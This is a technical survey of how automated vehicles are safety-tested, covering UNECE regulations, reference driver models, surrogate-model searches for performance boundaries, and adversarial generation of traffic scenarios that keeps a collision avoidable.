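The fuzzy safety model braked earlier than the human driver in 28 of the 38 cut-ins, and the median difference was 0.7 seconds. In five cut-ins, it braked more than 2 seconds earlier. Once, it braked for a vehicle that was still two lanes away. In an earlier study by Mattas and colleagues of everyday motorway driving, it also reacted to vehicles that never left their lane.

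Olleja and colleagues conclude that performance model 1 is not careful enough and the fuzzy safety model is probably too careful. They excluded cases of distraction, which could mean that the recorded drivers were unusually good. But two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and the researchers think the group as a whole was average or worse. If so, a careful driver would brake earlier than these drivers did, which makes performance model 1 look worse and the fuzzy safety model somewhat better. The recordings cannot show how either model performs in cut-ins that human drivers fail to handle.

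### A human standard or a physical one?

An autopilot can react in less than 1.15 seconds. Suppose it also waits until the car has drifted 0.375 metres, but then immediately brakes at 6.5 metres per second squared. In the example, it avoids a collision if the starting gap is at least 11.4 metres, compared with 24.7 metres for performance model 1. Almost all of the difference comes from the reaction delay. If the tester uses performance model 1 to discard unpreventable tests, they will discard every cut-in between those two distances, although a fast autopilot could avoid the collision.

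UNECE acknowledges the problem in the annex, where it expects automated systems to prevent some of the collisions that are unpreventable by human standards. A general clause also requires them to avoid any collision they safely can. This clause is stricter than the driver models but harder to test because it gives no numbers.

The standard could instead be purely physical, based on critical gaps calculated from vehicle dynamics. Braking at 6.5 metres per second squared from the other car's first sideways movement would prevent a collision from a starting gap of 7.7 metres. But at that moment a cut-in cannot be distinguished from ordinary drifting, so an autopilot that met this standard would have to brake hard whenever a nearby car drifted within its lane. This would annoy passengers and endanger the vehicles behind.

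A physical standard also depends on which actions it allows, such as steering into an empty lane on the other side. All the standards in the table take the starting speeds as given, so they don't account for whether a careful driver would have slowed down before the cut-in.

Reporting both limits would make sense. A crash at a starting gap of 20 metres would then be classed as one that would also have happened under performance model 1, but that a faster reaction could have prevented. Approval could depend on the human standard while developers worked on the remaining cases.

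Waymo also uses reference drivers. In 2022 it described NIEON, a model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. No real driver meets this standard all the time, because people are sometimes tired or distracted. *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, June 2026) reports on a newer model called ReD. Waymo compares it to a crash-test dummy that stands in for a human driver's behaviour instead of a human body.

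### The wider regulation on automated driving

Regulation No. 157 does not cover driving at yield signs or traffic lights in a city. The newer Regulation No. 185 covers systems that do all of the driving, on any kind of road the manufacturer designs them for. A UN forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

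The regulation is not yet in force. Under the United Nations' treaty notice (2026), countries have six months to object to the draft it received on 28 July. The regulation is expected to take effect in January 2027. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for a second group of countries, including the United States. Each of these countries starts its own process for adopting all or part of the text, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

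According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will have to show that their systems drive at least as well as a competent human driver, using evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. They must also show that their simulations are credible.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the paragraphs on scenario tests. Foretellix sells software for meeting these requirements, so it has an interest in making them sound demanding, but the quoted passages are fairly specific. A manufacturer has to document how it finds and generates scenarios, using recorded data, expert knowledge and random methods. The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations and system failures, such as a broken sensor. "Critical" means that the system has to act promptly to avoid a crash or make it less severe, so a test can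 be critical even if the system passes it easily.

The manufacturer must also explore the range of parameter values with suitable techniques and justify its choice of scenarios. It sets its own measure and target for how much of the system's operating conditions the tests cover, and the authorities assess whether the result is sufficient. This evidence could include a sweep with interval refinement or another method of searching for the boundary.

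Regulation No. 157 points manufacturers to two particular driver models, but the new rules do not. According to a summary of proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they define a competent and careful driver. They may use a reference driver, a description of good behaviour or a combination, and no approach is preferred. This allows for better models than those of 2021, but two manufacturers could classify the same 20-metre cut-in differently and both follow the guidance.

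Work on a second phase has begun. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether autopilots built as a single neural network need separate requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's concerns include how hard it is to reproduce these systems' behaviour and to find the cause of an accident.

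## Searching for the boundary with a learned model of the test results

A manufacturer that has to explore a range of parameter values can sweep two or three parameters, but not many more. A grid with n values for each of d parameters takes nᵈ runs. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the space of tests, so only about nᵈ⁻¹ of these runs lie close to it. The next table gives the numbers for 20 values per parameter.

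| Parameters | Runs for the whole grid | Points near the boundary (roughly) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 400 | 20 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 400 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 160,000 |

A search that ran only the tests near the boundary would avoid 95 per cent of the runs in every row, but the number of runs would still grow twentyfold with each new parameter. Halving intervals has the same weakness, because with five parameters the tester has to repeat the halving of one parameter's interval for each of the 160,000 combinations of the other four.

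To do better, a program has to infer the boundary's position between the points it has tested. If a boundary in a five-parameter space were flat, five suitably placed points on it would determine its position everywhere. Real boundaries curve and sometimes end abruptly, so locating them takes more tests, but a reasonably smooth one needs far fewer than 160,000.

### How the search chooses the next test

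A surrogate model is a statistical model that predicts the result of a simulation from its parameters. It answers in a fraction of a second, so a program can consult it about thousands of tests before running any of them. The search has four steps:

1. Run a small number of tests spread over the whole parameter space.
2. Fit the surrogate model to the results.
3. Generate many candidate tests and use the model to score how much each would probably reveal about the boundary.
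4. Run the candidates with the highest scores, add their results to the data and return to step 2.

The search stops when it has used all its allotted runs. When several computers run tests at once, testing only the best candidates can be wasteful because they are often close together and would give similar results. Cluster sampling, one of the methods compared in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026), therefore groups the candidates near the predicted boundary and spreads the tests over the groups.

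Some surrogate models predict whether the vehicle will pass or fail a test. In *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019) used a Gaussian process classifier to estimate the probability of failure in each untested scenario for a vehicle approaching a traffic jam. Other models predict a numerical measure of danger. The model in *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis* (2022), for example, predicts how close two vehicles come within ten seconds of a cut-in.

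The scoring rule has to balance two aims, testing near the suspected boundary and looking at places that nobody has tested yet. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, multiplies a term for each:

score = uᵍ × Dʷ

Here u is the share of pairs with differing verdicts among the tested points nearest the candidate. D is the average distance from the candidate to those points, and the exponents g and w set the weight of each term. A candidate scores highly if those points are far away and their verdicts differ.

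This lane-change example uses an invented autopilot. The ego vehicle travels at 10 metres per second, and the tester varies the arriving distance and the front distance from 0 to 160 metres. The autopilot changes lanes if the arriving distance is at least 90 metres and the front distance is at least 40 metres. Otherwise it stays in its lane. The search is not given this rule. It first tests the four corners of the range and the centre, and only the corner where both distances are 160 metres gives progress.

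The table shows the scores of five candidates, calculated from the two nearest tested points with both exponents set to 1. With these settings, the score is zero if the two points have the same test result. Otherwise, it is their average distance from the candidate in metres.

| Arriving distance / front distance | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 m / 110 m | 58.3 | already run | already run |
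| 130 m / 60 m | 0 | 51.9 | already run |
| 140 m / 30 m | 0 | 0 | 33.8 |
| 100 m / 100 m | 56.6 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 40 m / 40 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In round 1, the search runs 130/110, which lies between the centre (caution) and the far corner (progress), and the ego vehicle changes lanes. This gives 130/60 a neighbour with a different verdict, which raises the score of 130/60 from zero to 51.9, so the search runs it in round 2. The ego vehicle changes lanes again. In round 3, the search runs 140/30, and the ego vehicle stays in its lane.

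After eight runs, the tester knows that at long arriving distances the autopilot probably needs a front distance of between 30 and 60 metres. The limit on the arriving distance is still uncertain, somewhere between 80 and 130 metres, and later rounds would narrow that range.

### Mullins's search for performance boundaries

Mullins developed this search for US naval test facilities, and the main case study is of an unmanned underwater vehicle. Mullins also published the method in a 2018 journal paper with Stankiewicz, Hawthorne and Gupta, and researchers who test cars have since built on it.

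Engineers had already concentrated tests where results change abruptly, but mostly to make the surrogate model more accurate. Mullins uses the model only to find pairs of nearly identical scenarios with different outcomes. Such a pair helps a developer because the cause of the change must lie in the few differences between the two scenarios.

Mullins first tried the search on artificial problems with known boundaries and compared it with tests spread evenly over the space. With two parameters, the search converged after about 500 tests and the even spread after 1,100. With three parameters, the figures were 12,100 and 26,200. The search roughly halved the number of tests in both cases, but adding the third parameter multiplied the number it needed by about 24.

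Parameters that have no effect on the result also hinder the search, because they make similar tests look far apart. When Mullins added up to ten of them, the search did hardly better than spreading the tests evenly. An improved version estimates how much each parameter matters and shrinks distances along the unimportant ones. Its precision, the share of tests that land near the boundary, fell by only about 15 per cent.

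The underwater mission had 18 parameters, including the start time, the positions of obstacles and the period in which the vehicle had to transmit data. Mullins collected 883,000 valid runs with the improved search and 850,000 with an even spread. Both sets cover the parameter space sparsely, since a grid with only two values for each parameter already has 262,144 points.

The search put at least 50 per cent more of its tests on the rarer boundaries, such as the one between total success and total failure. On average, its tests were about 10 per cent closer to a boundary than evenly spread tests were. This is a modest gain, and it came from testing a vehicle whose software the team had deliberately made imperfect so that every kind of outcome would occur.

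### A gradient search for following cars

*Safety Performance Boundary Identification of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) applies a surrogate model to a row of three cars. The leading car brakes suddenly, the automated car behind it has to respond, and a third car follows. The parameters are the leading car's braking rate, the gap in front of the automated car and the initial speed shared by all three cars. Each parameter takes 40 values, which gives a grid of 64,000 scenarios.

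The surrogate model is a small neural network that predicts the lowest time to collision in a run. To choose its training data, Wang and colleagues divided the parameter space into 64 blocks and ran 640 tests in each round. The first round treats all blocks equally. After that, each block receives tests in proportion to

weight = 0.5 × model error + 0.5 × range of results

so that more tests go to blocks where the model predicts badly or the danger varies a lot. The model's error stopped falling noticeably after the fourth round, at 2,560 runs or 4 per cent of the grid.

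The program then used the model to look for the boundary. From each of 640 random starting points, it moved step by step in the direction that most quickly reduced the predicted time to collision, and noted where the prediction reached zero. These steps needed no simulation. It then fitted a smooth surface through the points it had found.

Wang and colleagues checked the surface against simulations of all 64,000 scenarios. It correctly classified 97.42 per cent of the collisions and wrongly classified 0.29 per cent of the other scenarios as collisions.

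This is a good result for 4 per cent of the runs, but the task was fairly easy. The "autopilot" was the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that calculates acceleration from the car's speed, its gap to the car ahead and the difference between their speeds. Its behaviour changes gradually, and it never has to choose between waiting and going ahead.

The fitted surface also gives exactly one limiting speed for each combination of braking rate and gap, so it cannot represent a verdict that changes more than once. However many tests the program ran, the surface could not represent Apollo's merge from 15 metres per second, where caution changes to progress, back to caution, and then to progress again.

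With few parameters, it may be practical to test the full grid without a learned model. Wang and colleagues estimate that a cut-in with five parameters and ten values for each has 9.76 million scenarios, which would take 1.85 years to test. Their figure is 5¹⁰, but the correct number is 10⁵, or 100,000. At their assumed speed of ten times real time, those tests would take about a week.

### Searching around real crashes

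*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) points out that most searches in simulation let the tester choose the parameters instead of deriving them from crash records. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) started from 143 crashes between two passenger cars in CIMSS-TA, a Chinese database of crashes recorded on video. It took the parameter ranges for rear-end collisions, the most common type, from reconstructions of these crashes.

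In the tests, Apollo 7.0 drives the rear car. There are four parameters:

- Apollo's speed, from 9 to 16.5 metres per second
- the speed of the car ahead, from 5.5 to 15.5 metres per second
- the gap, from 13.5 to 32.5 metres
- the braking rate of the car ahead, up to 1.85 metres per second squared

Zhou searches a grid of 60,480 scenarios without a surrogate model, arguing that searches that use one depend heavily on its accuracy. The algorithm starts from a scenario it has already run, changes one parameter by a random amount and runs an untested scenario near the result. The changes are small after a crash but can reach 80 per cent of the parameter's range after a harmless run.

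If the new scenario is more dangerous than the old one, the search continues from there. If it is less dangerous, the search may still accept it, with probability

P = exp(−Δ / T)

where Δ is the increase in the lowest time to collision and T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. This technique is called simulated annealing. For an increase of 0.5 seconds, the probability is 61 per cent when T is 1 but only 0.7 per cent when T is 0.1. Early on, the search can therefore leave one group of crashes and find another.

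Zhou compared the algorithm with random testing, a simpler version of itself, and a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the most dangerous scenarios found so far. A near-crash is a run in which the time to collision falls to half a second or less without an impact.

| Method | Crash scenarios found | Near-crash scenarios found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou's algorithm | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| Simpler version | 78.1% | 77.4% |
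| Genetic algorithm | 77.3% | 82.8% |
| Random testing | 25.1% | 25.8% |

The algorithm achieved this in 11,000 runs, or 18 per cent of the grid. Zhou gives the same number of runs for random testing and the genetic algorithm, but the published percentages are consistent only if each of the three other methods had about 15,000. If so, the algorithm's advantage is larger than the table suggests. The abstract also reports 84 per cent coverage of all safety-critical scenarios, but that figure is the share of the algorithm's runs that were safety-critical. Coverage works out at about 82 per cent.

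Many of the crashes may reveal little about Apollo's decisions. Suppose Apollo is travelling at 16.5 metres per second, 13.5 metres behind a car travelling at 5.5 metres per second. If version 7.0 has the braking limits given earlier for Apollo, it needs 1.5 seconds to reach full braking. In that time it would gain 14.25 metres on the other car, so it would crash even if it reacted instantly and the other car did not brake. The near-crashes are more useful for finding the boundary.

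Zhou had to test a much larger share of the grid than Wang and colleagues, but every crash in the results happened in a simulation of a complete autopilot. A surrogate model only predicts where the boundary is, so a tester still has to run scenarios on both sides to confirm it.

### Where the model misleads the search

In the lane-change example, the candidate at 40/40 scored zero in every round. Suppose the invented autopilot also has a fault that makes it change lanes and crash when both distances are between 30 and 50 metres. The autopilot was cautious in all the tests around this area, so u is zero there. The rule multiplies u by the distance to the nearest test, so the score is zero however long that distance is, and the rule would not choose a test there.

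Wang and colleagues' weights do not fully solve this problem, because the program can measure the model's error only where it has run tests. If every test in a block happens to miss the fault, the block looks well understood. The simplest remedy is to spread some of the runs evenly, regardless of the model's predictions.

*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (2022) adds random tests in each round, and tests where the model's predictions are highest and lowest, since the model may be badly wrong there. The method stops when the largest difference between prediction and simulation is small enough, and gives an error rate and a significance level for the result. But an error rate of 1 per cent still leaves room for serious faults, since LGSVL's accident band at the yield-sign crossing covered at most 1.2 of 320 metres, or 0.4 per cent of the range.

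Small failure regions also become harder to hit as the number of parameters grows. A region that takes up a twentieth of the range of each of three parameters fills only 1/8,000 of the space. If Wang and colleagues' first 640 tests were random, there would be a 92 per cent chance that all of them missed it. With 2,560 random tests, the chance would still be 73 per cent.

When there are several failure regions, a search that always moves towards greater danger tends to end up in the nearest one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient search can get stuck this way. To address this, *From Particles to Perils* (2026) chooses starting scenarios as far as possible from those already run, passes them to an existing search tool, and uses the results to guide the next choice.

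*Dynasto* (2026) avoids counting one fault many times by removing duplicate failures and grouping the rest by what happened, for instance whether one car cut in beside the other. The number of groups is more useful than the number of crashes for comparing two search methods.

Models that predict a number are unreliable near sharp jumps in the test results. Suppose an autopilot waits at an arriving distance of 60 metres, with a lowest time to collision of 6 seconds, and goes ahead safely at 70 metres, with one of 3 seconds. At 62 metres, it pulls out too late and crashes. A smooth model fitted to the two safe tests predicts about 5.4 seconds at 62 metres, which doesn't indicate a crash. A model of the verdicts would show a change from caution to progress between 60 and 70 metres, so the search would run a test there even though both earlier tests were safe.

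*Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* takes this second approach and learns only which side of a boundary each point lies on. According to the paper, predicting the numerical result is more efficient where results change smoothly. For an autopilot that switches between waiting and going ahead, it would make sense to use both approaches, with one model predicting the decision and another predicting how dangerous each decision turns out to be.

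Random test results draw the search to the wrong places. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) widened the zone of mixed results around an artificial boundary. The search still found the right area at first, but once the zone filled the whole parameter space, it did no better than spreading the tests evenly.

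Isolated odd results are worse, because the search treats each one as a boundary and uses runs to explore around it. In Mullins's experiments, the search's performance dropped steeply as the share of such results rose from 0 to 10 per cent, though it still did better than evenly spread runs.

Repeating each test separates a real boundary from chance. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) tested TFv6, a recent driving network, on passing between two parked cars as the gap narrowed. The study ran each width several times and plotted how often TFv6 attempted the gap. The curve shows a clear width at which TFv6 begins to refuse, with a bootstrap interval that estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the recorded runs.

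That study varied a single parameter and needed no surrogate model. With several parameters, repeating each test cancels much of the saving from using a model. Running each of Wang and colleagues' 2,560 tests ten times would take 25,600 runs, or 40 per cent of the grid.

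## Making traffic harder while leaving the ego vehicle a way out

A vehicle's starting distance and speed only partly determine how dangerous it becomes. A vehicle that starts 80 metres from a merging point may keep its speed, brake to let the ego vehicle in, or accelerate and close the gap. A generator that also alters these later movements can produce much harder traffic, but it can also produce traffic in which no autopilot could avoid a collision. Some methods therefore measure how much room the ego vehicle has left and reduce that room without running any autopilot. Others train the surrounding traffic against a particular autopilot and keep checking that a collision is still avoidable.

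### Measuring the room that is left

The drivable area at a given moment is the part of the road that the ego vehicle can reach by then without exceeding its acceleration limits, leaving the road or hitting anything. It includes only positions from which the vehicle can still avoid a collision until the end of the test.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second in a single lane and can brake or accelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared. After 2 seconds on an empty road, it can be anywhere from 10 to 30 metres further on, a stretch of 20 metres. If another vehicle is stopped 15 metres ahead, the stretch shrinks to about 4.4 metres, because the ego vehicle has to be able to stop in time. If that vehicle is 10 metres ahead, the ego vehicle must brake fully and immediately to avoid a crash. At any shorter distance, the drivable area is empty and the test is impossible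 to pass.

Althoff and Lutz were the first to generate tests this way, in *Automatic Generation of Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Collision Avoidance of Road Vehicles* (2018). Their program slightly changes each vehicle's starting position or speed, recalculates the drivable area, and works out which combination of changes would bring the area closest to a target. If the new scenario leaves no drivable area, the program keeps halving the change to the most influential value until some area returns.

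In one example, a construction site on a country road blocks the ego vehicle's lane for 60 metres while a truck and a car are coming the other way. The program moved the truck into the narrow stretch, raised its speed from 8.3 to 13.5 metres per second, and raised the ego vehicle's speed from 18 to 27.5. The ego vehicle then has to brake hard for the truck and get through the gap just before the car arrives.

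The program can also make a test hard by giving the ego vehicle a reckless start. In the simplest example, a stationary obstacle blocks a straight lane, and the program raises the ego vehicle's initial speed from 20 to 44.8 metres per second (161 km/h). The ego vehicle can still get past the obstacle, but a careful autopilot would never have been driving that fast.

### Changing whole trajectories at an intersection

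The 2018 method worked only on roads without intersections and left the vehicles' later movements alone. Klischat and Althoff, in *Generating Critical Test Scenarios for Automated Vehicles with Evolutionary Algorithms*, removed both restrictions. For each surrounding vehicle, their program adds three changes to the original movement along the lane:

new position(t) = old position(t) + s + v × t + ½ × a × t²

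Here s shifts the starting position, v changes the speed by up to 3 metres per second, and a changes the acceleration by up to 5 metres per second squared. Sideways movements stay as they were. The program then looks for the changes that minimise

cost = ∫₀ᵀ (A(t) − γ × A₀(t))² dt

where A(t) is the drivable area at time t, A₀(t) is the drivable area without any traffic, T is 3 seconds, and γ is the fraction of the area that should remain.

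The target alone does not keep the test solvable. If γ is 0.1, a scenario with no drivable area is closer to the target than one that keeps more than 20 per cent of the original area. Klischat and Althoff therefore require that some drivable area remain. The surrounding vehicles must also not collide with each other, so a repair step moves any scenario with such a collision to the nearest one without any.

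The search for a minimum uses particle swarm optimisation. Many candidate scenarios move through the space of possible changes, each drawn towards its own best version so far and the best version found by any candidate. Before and during the search, the program discards starting positions from which a vehicle could never touch the drivable area.

In the intersection example, the ego vehicle approaches at 7.1 metres per second among three other vehicles that hardly restrict it. The search over nine values, with 90 candidates and 45 rounds, took 22 minutes on a laptop processor. In the resulting scenario, a car from the left ignores the ego vehicle's right of way while braking at 2 metres per second squared, and the ego vehicle has to brake hard or swerve right.

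A second example starts from recorded motorway traffic, with the ego vehicle travelling at 14.85 metres per second. The program took almost three and a half hours to choose 39 values for 13 vehicles. After 2.6 seconds, a vehicle changing lanes and several others close by leave the ego vehicle very little space.

The search doesn't use an autopilot, so the same scenarios can be used to compare several autopilots. But the check for a way out covers only 3 seconds. With the assumed braking of 5 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle needs 1.4 seconds to stop from 7.1 metres per second, so in the intersection test a complete stop fits within the check. From 20 metres per second it needs 4 seconds, so a scenario could pass the check even though a crash in the fourth second is already unavoidable.

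A small drivable area does not always make the decision difficult. If the only way out is to brake in the lane, an autopilot that brakes at every sign of danger will pass the test however little room remains. The decision is harder when the ego vehicle can either brake or overtake, even though it has more room.

### Scenario Factory and its second version

In *Scenario Factory*, Klischat, Irani Liu and colleagues applied the method on a large scale. They took 576 road networks in 46 cities from OpenStreetMap, a free online map, filled them with simulated traffic, and replaced one simulated vehicle in each scenario with the ego vehicle. They then used optimisation to make 1,402 scenarios harder. In most of them, the drivable area shrank to between 20 and 30 per cent of its original size. At one intersection in Putte, Belgium, the drivable area split in two, so the ego vehicle had to deal with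 an oncoming vehicle if it turned left and a bicycle if it drove straight on.

Traffic optimised in this way may no longer resemble human driving. *Scenario Factory 2.0* (Finkeldei, Thees and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with simulation modes that produce new traffic more or less similar to an existing scenario. The closest mode keeps each vehicle's original route and its starting time, place and speed, then lets models of human drivers take over. A looser mode keeps only the number of vehicles on each route, and the loosest keeps only the map. The new version also includes tools that build scenarios from written requirements and tools that steer the surrounding vehicles until the tested vehicle breaks a rule.

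In an example near Munich, the vehicle ahead slows down to turn right while the ego vehicle drives straight, with an initial time to collision of 2.42 seconds. The drivable-area tool cut the time to collision to 0.17 seconds by changing the ego vehicle's starting speed. Simulating the modified scenario again with human driver models raised it to 0.87 seconds.

The second simulation made the test more realistic and left more room for error. If the vehicle ahead keeps its speed and the ego vehicle brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle can avoid a collision only if the closing speed is at most 1.7 metres per second when the time to collision is 0.17 seconds, or 8.7 metres per second when it is 0.87 seconds.

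### ScenePilot: training traffic against one driving policy

In Ruan and colleagues' ScenePilot, a small neural network controls the surrounding traffic. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) teaches it to cause collisions that the ego vehicle could have avoided. The tested autopilot drives the ego vehicle during this training, and its driving policy stays fixed.

At every 0.1-second simulation step, the generator receives two numbers. The first is a risk value between 0 and 1, which a second network predicts from the current situation and updates as more collisions occur. The second is a feasibility score, which uses the RSS rules for safe distances but assumes that vehicles react instantly and brake as hard as they can.

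To calculate this score, the program first finds the distance the ego vehicle needs. If it follows another vehicle, this is normally its own stopping distance minus that of the vehicle ahead. ScenePilot allows the ego vehicle to brake at 3 metres per second squared and the others at 4. With the ego vehicle at 20 metres per second and the other at 10, the required distance is

20² / (2 × 3) − 10² / (2 × 4) = 54.2 metres

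The program does a similar calculation for the sideways distance and credits the ego vehicle with room it could still gain by steering or braking before the impact. The score is then

σ = 1 − √(x² + y²)

where x and y are the missing lengthways and sideways distances as fractions of what the ego vehicle needs. If 60 per cent is missing lengthways and 50 per cent sideways, the score is 0.22 and the situation counts as solvable. If 80 per cent is missing in both directions, the score is −0.13 and it counts as impossible.

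Training aims to maximize the total risk over a run while keeping the total feasibility score at or above a threshold ε. A run could meet that threshold and still contain a brief impossible moment, so Ruan and colleagues check every step. If the score is below the threshold or about to fall below it, the training rewards movements that restore feasibility. Otherwise, it rewards risk.

They also vary the threshold ε between 0 and 0.35 so that the generator produces less extreme cases too. For the scenarios they list, 37.6 per cent of training runs ended in a collision when ε was below 0.1, 10.7 per cent when it was between 0.2 and 0.3, and none when it was 0.35.

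The score is an estimate and can be wrong in either direction. It assumes braking at 3 metres per second squared, which takes 66.7 metres to stop a car travelling at 20 metres per second. Braking at 6.5 takes only 30.8 metres, so a real car could avoid a collision in some situations that the score counts as impossible. The score also assumes an instant reaction, which makes other situations look easier than they are for any real autopilot. Taken literally, the published formula gives a negative score to a vehicle straight ahead in the same lane, however far away it is, because the two vehicles overlap sideways. The program presumably handles that case separately.

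### Results for lane changes and intersections

Ruan and colleagues tested ScenePilot in SafeBench, a set of eight traffic situations in the Carla simulator, with ten routes for each. They trained the generator against one driving policy, kept the ten most dangerous runs on each route, and replayed them with that policy and two others. They compared the results with those of seven other generators. The strongest of these were ChatScene and ScenGE, which both generate scenarios as program code.

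*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes ScenGE, a program in which a large language model uses traffic rules and accident records to generate a vehicle or pedestrian that endangers the ego vehicle. The program then changes the paths of surrounding vehicles to restrict the ego vehicle's room to maneuver and block its view.

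The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision, averaged over the three driving policies. SafeBench has no merge test, so only the lane change and the four intersection tests are relevant.

| Situation | ScenePilot | ChatScene | ScenGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 99% | 95% | 84% |
| Another vehicle runs a red light | 93% | 79% | 82% |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 89% | 75% | 75% |
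| Right turn | 91% | 78% | 76% |
| Crossing without signals | 79% | 86% | 86% |
| Average of all eight situations | 89.3% | 83.1% | 82.0% |

ScenePilot's lead of 6.2 percentage points over ChatScene comes mainly from turns and red lights. At crossings without signals, both rivals caused more collisions.

A higher collision rate is an advantage only if the collisions were avoidable. Ruan and colleagues compared ScenePilot and ChatScene on this point, but not the other generators. They measured the share of moments before each crash when the ego vehicle had no way out, leaving out the last 0.8 seconds, when most crashes can no longer be prevented. ScenePilot's share was much lower than ChatScene's.

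The collision rates are hard to interpret because each driving policy receives only four inputs: the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, its turning rate, and whether there is a vehicle in front. It has no information about a car approaching from the side. A collision with that car may have been physically avoidable, but it is weak evidence of how an autopilot with cameras and lidar would perform.

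Retraining provides better evidence that many of the tests were solvable. Ruan and colleagues trained the ego vehicle's policy further on scenarios from eight of the ten routes, then tested it on scenarios that several generators produced for the other two.

| Training | Lane change | Left turn | All eight situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.5% | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| ChatScene's scenarios | 55.0% | 40.0% | 13.4% |
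| ScenePilot's scenarios | 12.5% | 7.5% | 7.2% |

If a retrained policy avoids the collision, the test had a solution in the simulator. At least nine in ten of these tests were therefore solvable. But the policy still had only its four inputs, so it cannot have learned to watch for cars from the side. It probably learned to drive more cautiously in general.

Long training can teach a policy to stop permanently. To exclude these cases, Ruan and colleagues accepted only versions of the policy that completed more than 30 per cent of the route, although the dangerous encounter usually comes after that point. The overall driving score, which includes route completion, rose from 0.525 to 0.898, so stopping early is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. They also reported the best of several saved versions, which makes both generators' results look somewhat better.

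### Counting collisions rewards impossible tests

*SaFeR* starts from a model trained on recorded traffic to predict how likely each small movement of a vehicle is. Twice a second, it takes the 20 most probable movements of one chosen vehicle and picks the one that brings that vehicle closest to the ego vehicle, as long as the ego vehicle could still escape, according to a learned estimate.

Each scenario then goes through two tests. In the first, the ego vehicle follows its recorded path without reacting, and the collision rate indicates whether the other vehicle poses a threat. In the second, a planning program called DiffusionPlanner drives the ego vehicle, and the solution rate measures how often it handles the scenario.

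| Generator | Collision rate | Solution rate |
|---|---|---|
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| SaFeR without the feasibility condition | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| ADV-BMT, an earlier generator | 91.5% | 32.4% |

Removing the feasibility condition raised the collision rate by 6.6 percentage points and lowered the solution rate by 33.8 points. Ranking the generators by collision rate alone would therefore put the two with the least solvable tests first.

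DiffusionPlanner may have failed tests that a better planner would have solved, so a low solution rate does not prove that the tests are impossible. SaFeR also used data from DiffusionPlanner's driving to train its feasibility estimate, which may give it an advantage in this comparison. A high solution rate also means that fewer tests can reveal weaknesses, since a planner that solves 86.5 per cent of the tests shows a weakness in at most 13.5 per cent of them.

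Liu and colleagues report that ScenGE produces 31.96 per cent more severe collision cases than the best earlier methods. In their abstract, they require the dangerous vehicle to behave plausibly but mention no test of whether a competent driver could have avoided the crash. A car that pulls out of a hidden driveway two metres ahead behaves plausibly, yet the ego vehicle can't avoid hitting it. Such cases become more likely when the ego vehicle has less room or its view is blocked. The result therefore shows that ScenGE is good at causing crashes, but it doesn't establish how many of them an autopilot should have prevented.

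*Teach-to-Crash* checks whether its collisions were avoidable, and counts one as avoidable if the ego vehicle had 5 metres of free space beside it. The paper calls the resulting figure weak evidence that a scenario reveals a correctable fault.

Tests with unavoidable collisions still have some use. Tuncali and Fainekos (2019) argue in *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* that designers need to know the point at which a vehicle can no longer avoid a crash, and they steer their search towards near misses and collisions that were almost avoidable. A test just beyond that point can also show whether an autopilot brakes before the impact, which makes injuries less severe. Such a test should score the impact speed rather than only whether the vehicle crashed.

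### Strict realism can remove the dangerous driver

A generator can also filter too strictly for realism, which removes most of the threats because dangerous movements are rare in recorded traffic. When *SaFeR* allowed only the 10 most probable movements instead of 20, the solution rate rose slightly, to 90.1 per cent, but the collision rate fell from 76.1 to 20.3 per cent. With 100 movements, the collision rate was 80.5 per cent, but the vehicle accelerated and braked much less like a human driver.

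Requiring lawful behaviour has a similar effect. CCTest assumes that an arriving vehicle keeps to the speed limit, which makes it easy to assign responsibility. A strict version of this requirement would exclude Klischat and Althoff's intersection scenario, in which a car ignores the ego vehicle's right of way. They accept that the other driver would be to blame for a crash, but they keep the scenario because the autopilot should still protect its passengers. Real drivers run red lights and fail to yield, so testing an autopilot only in law-abiding traffic does not show that it can cope with them.

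Solvability, lawfulness and realism are separate properties of a scenario, and much of the dispute comes from treating them as one. A car that runs a red light at moderate speed in full view breaks the law, but the ego vehicle may have plenty of time to stop. A child who steps out from behind a parked van may be doing nothing unusual and still be impossible to avoid.

How the other vehicles should behave depends on what the tester wants to show. They should obey the law when the test is whether the autopilot itself causes accidents, but when the test is how well it protects its passengers, they should be free to break the law as long as the ego vehicle still has a way out. It seems best to require a way out in both cases and to record unlawful or unusual behaviour with the result, so that a developer can see which failures depend on it.

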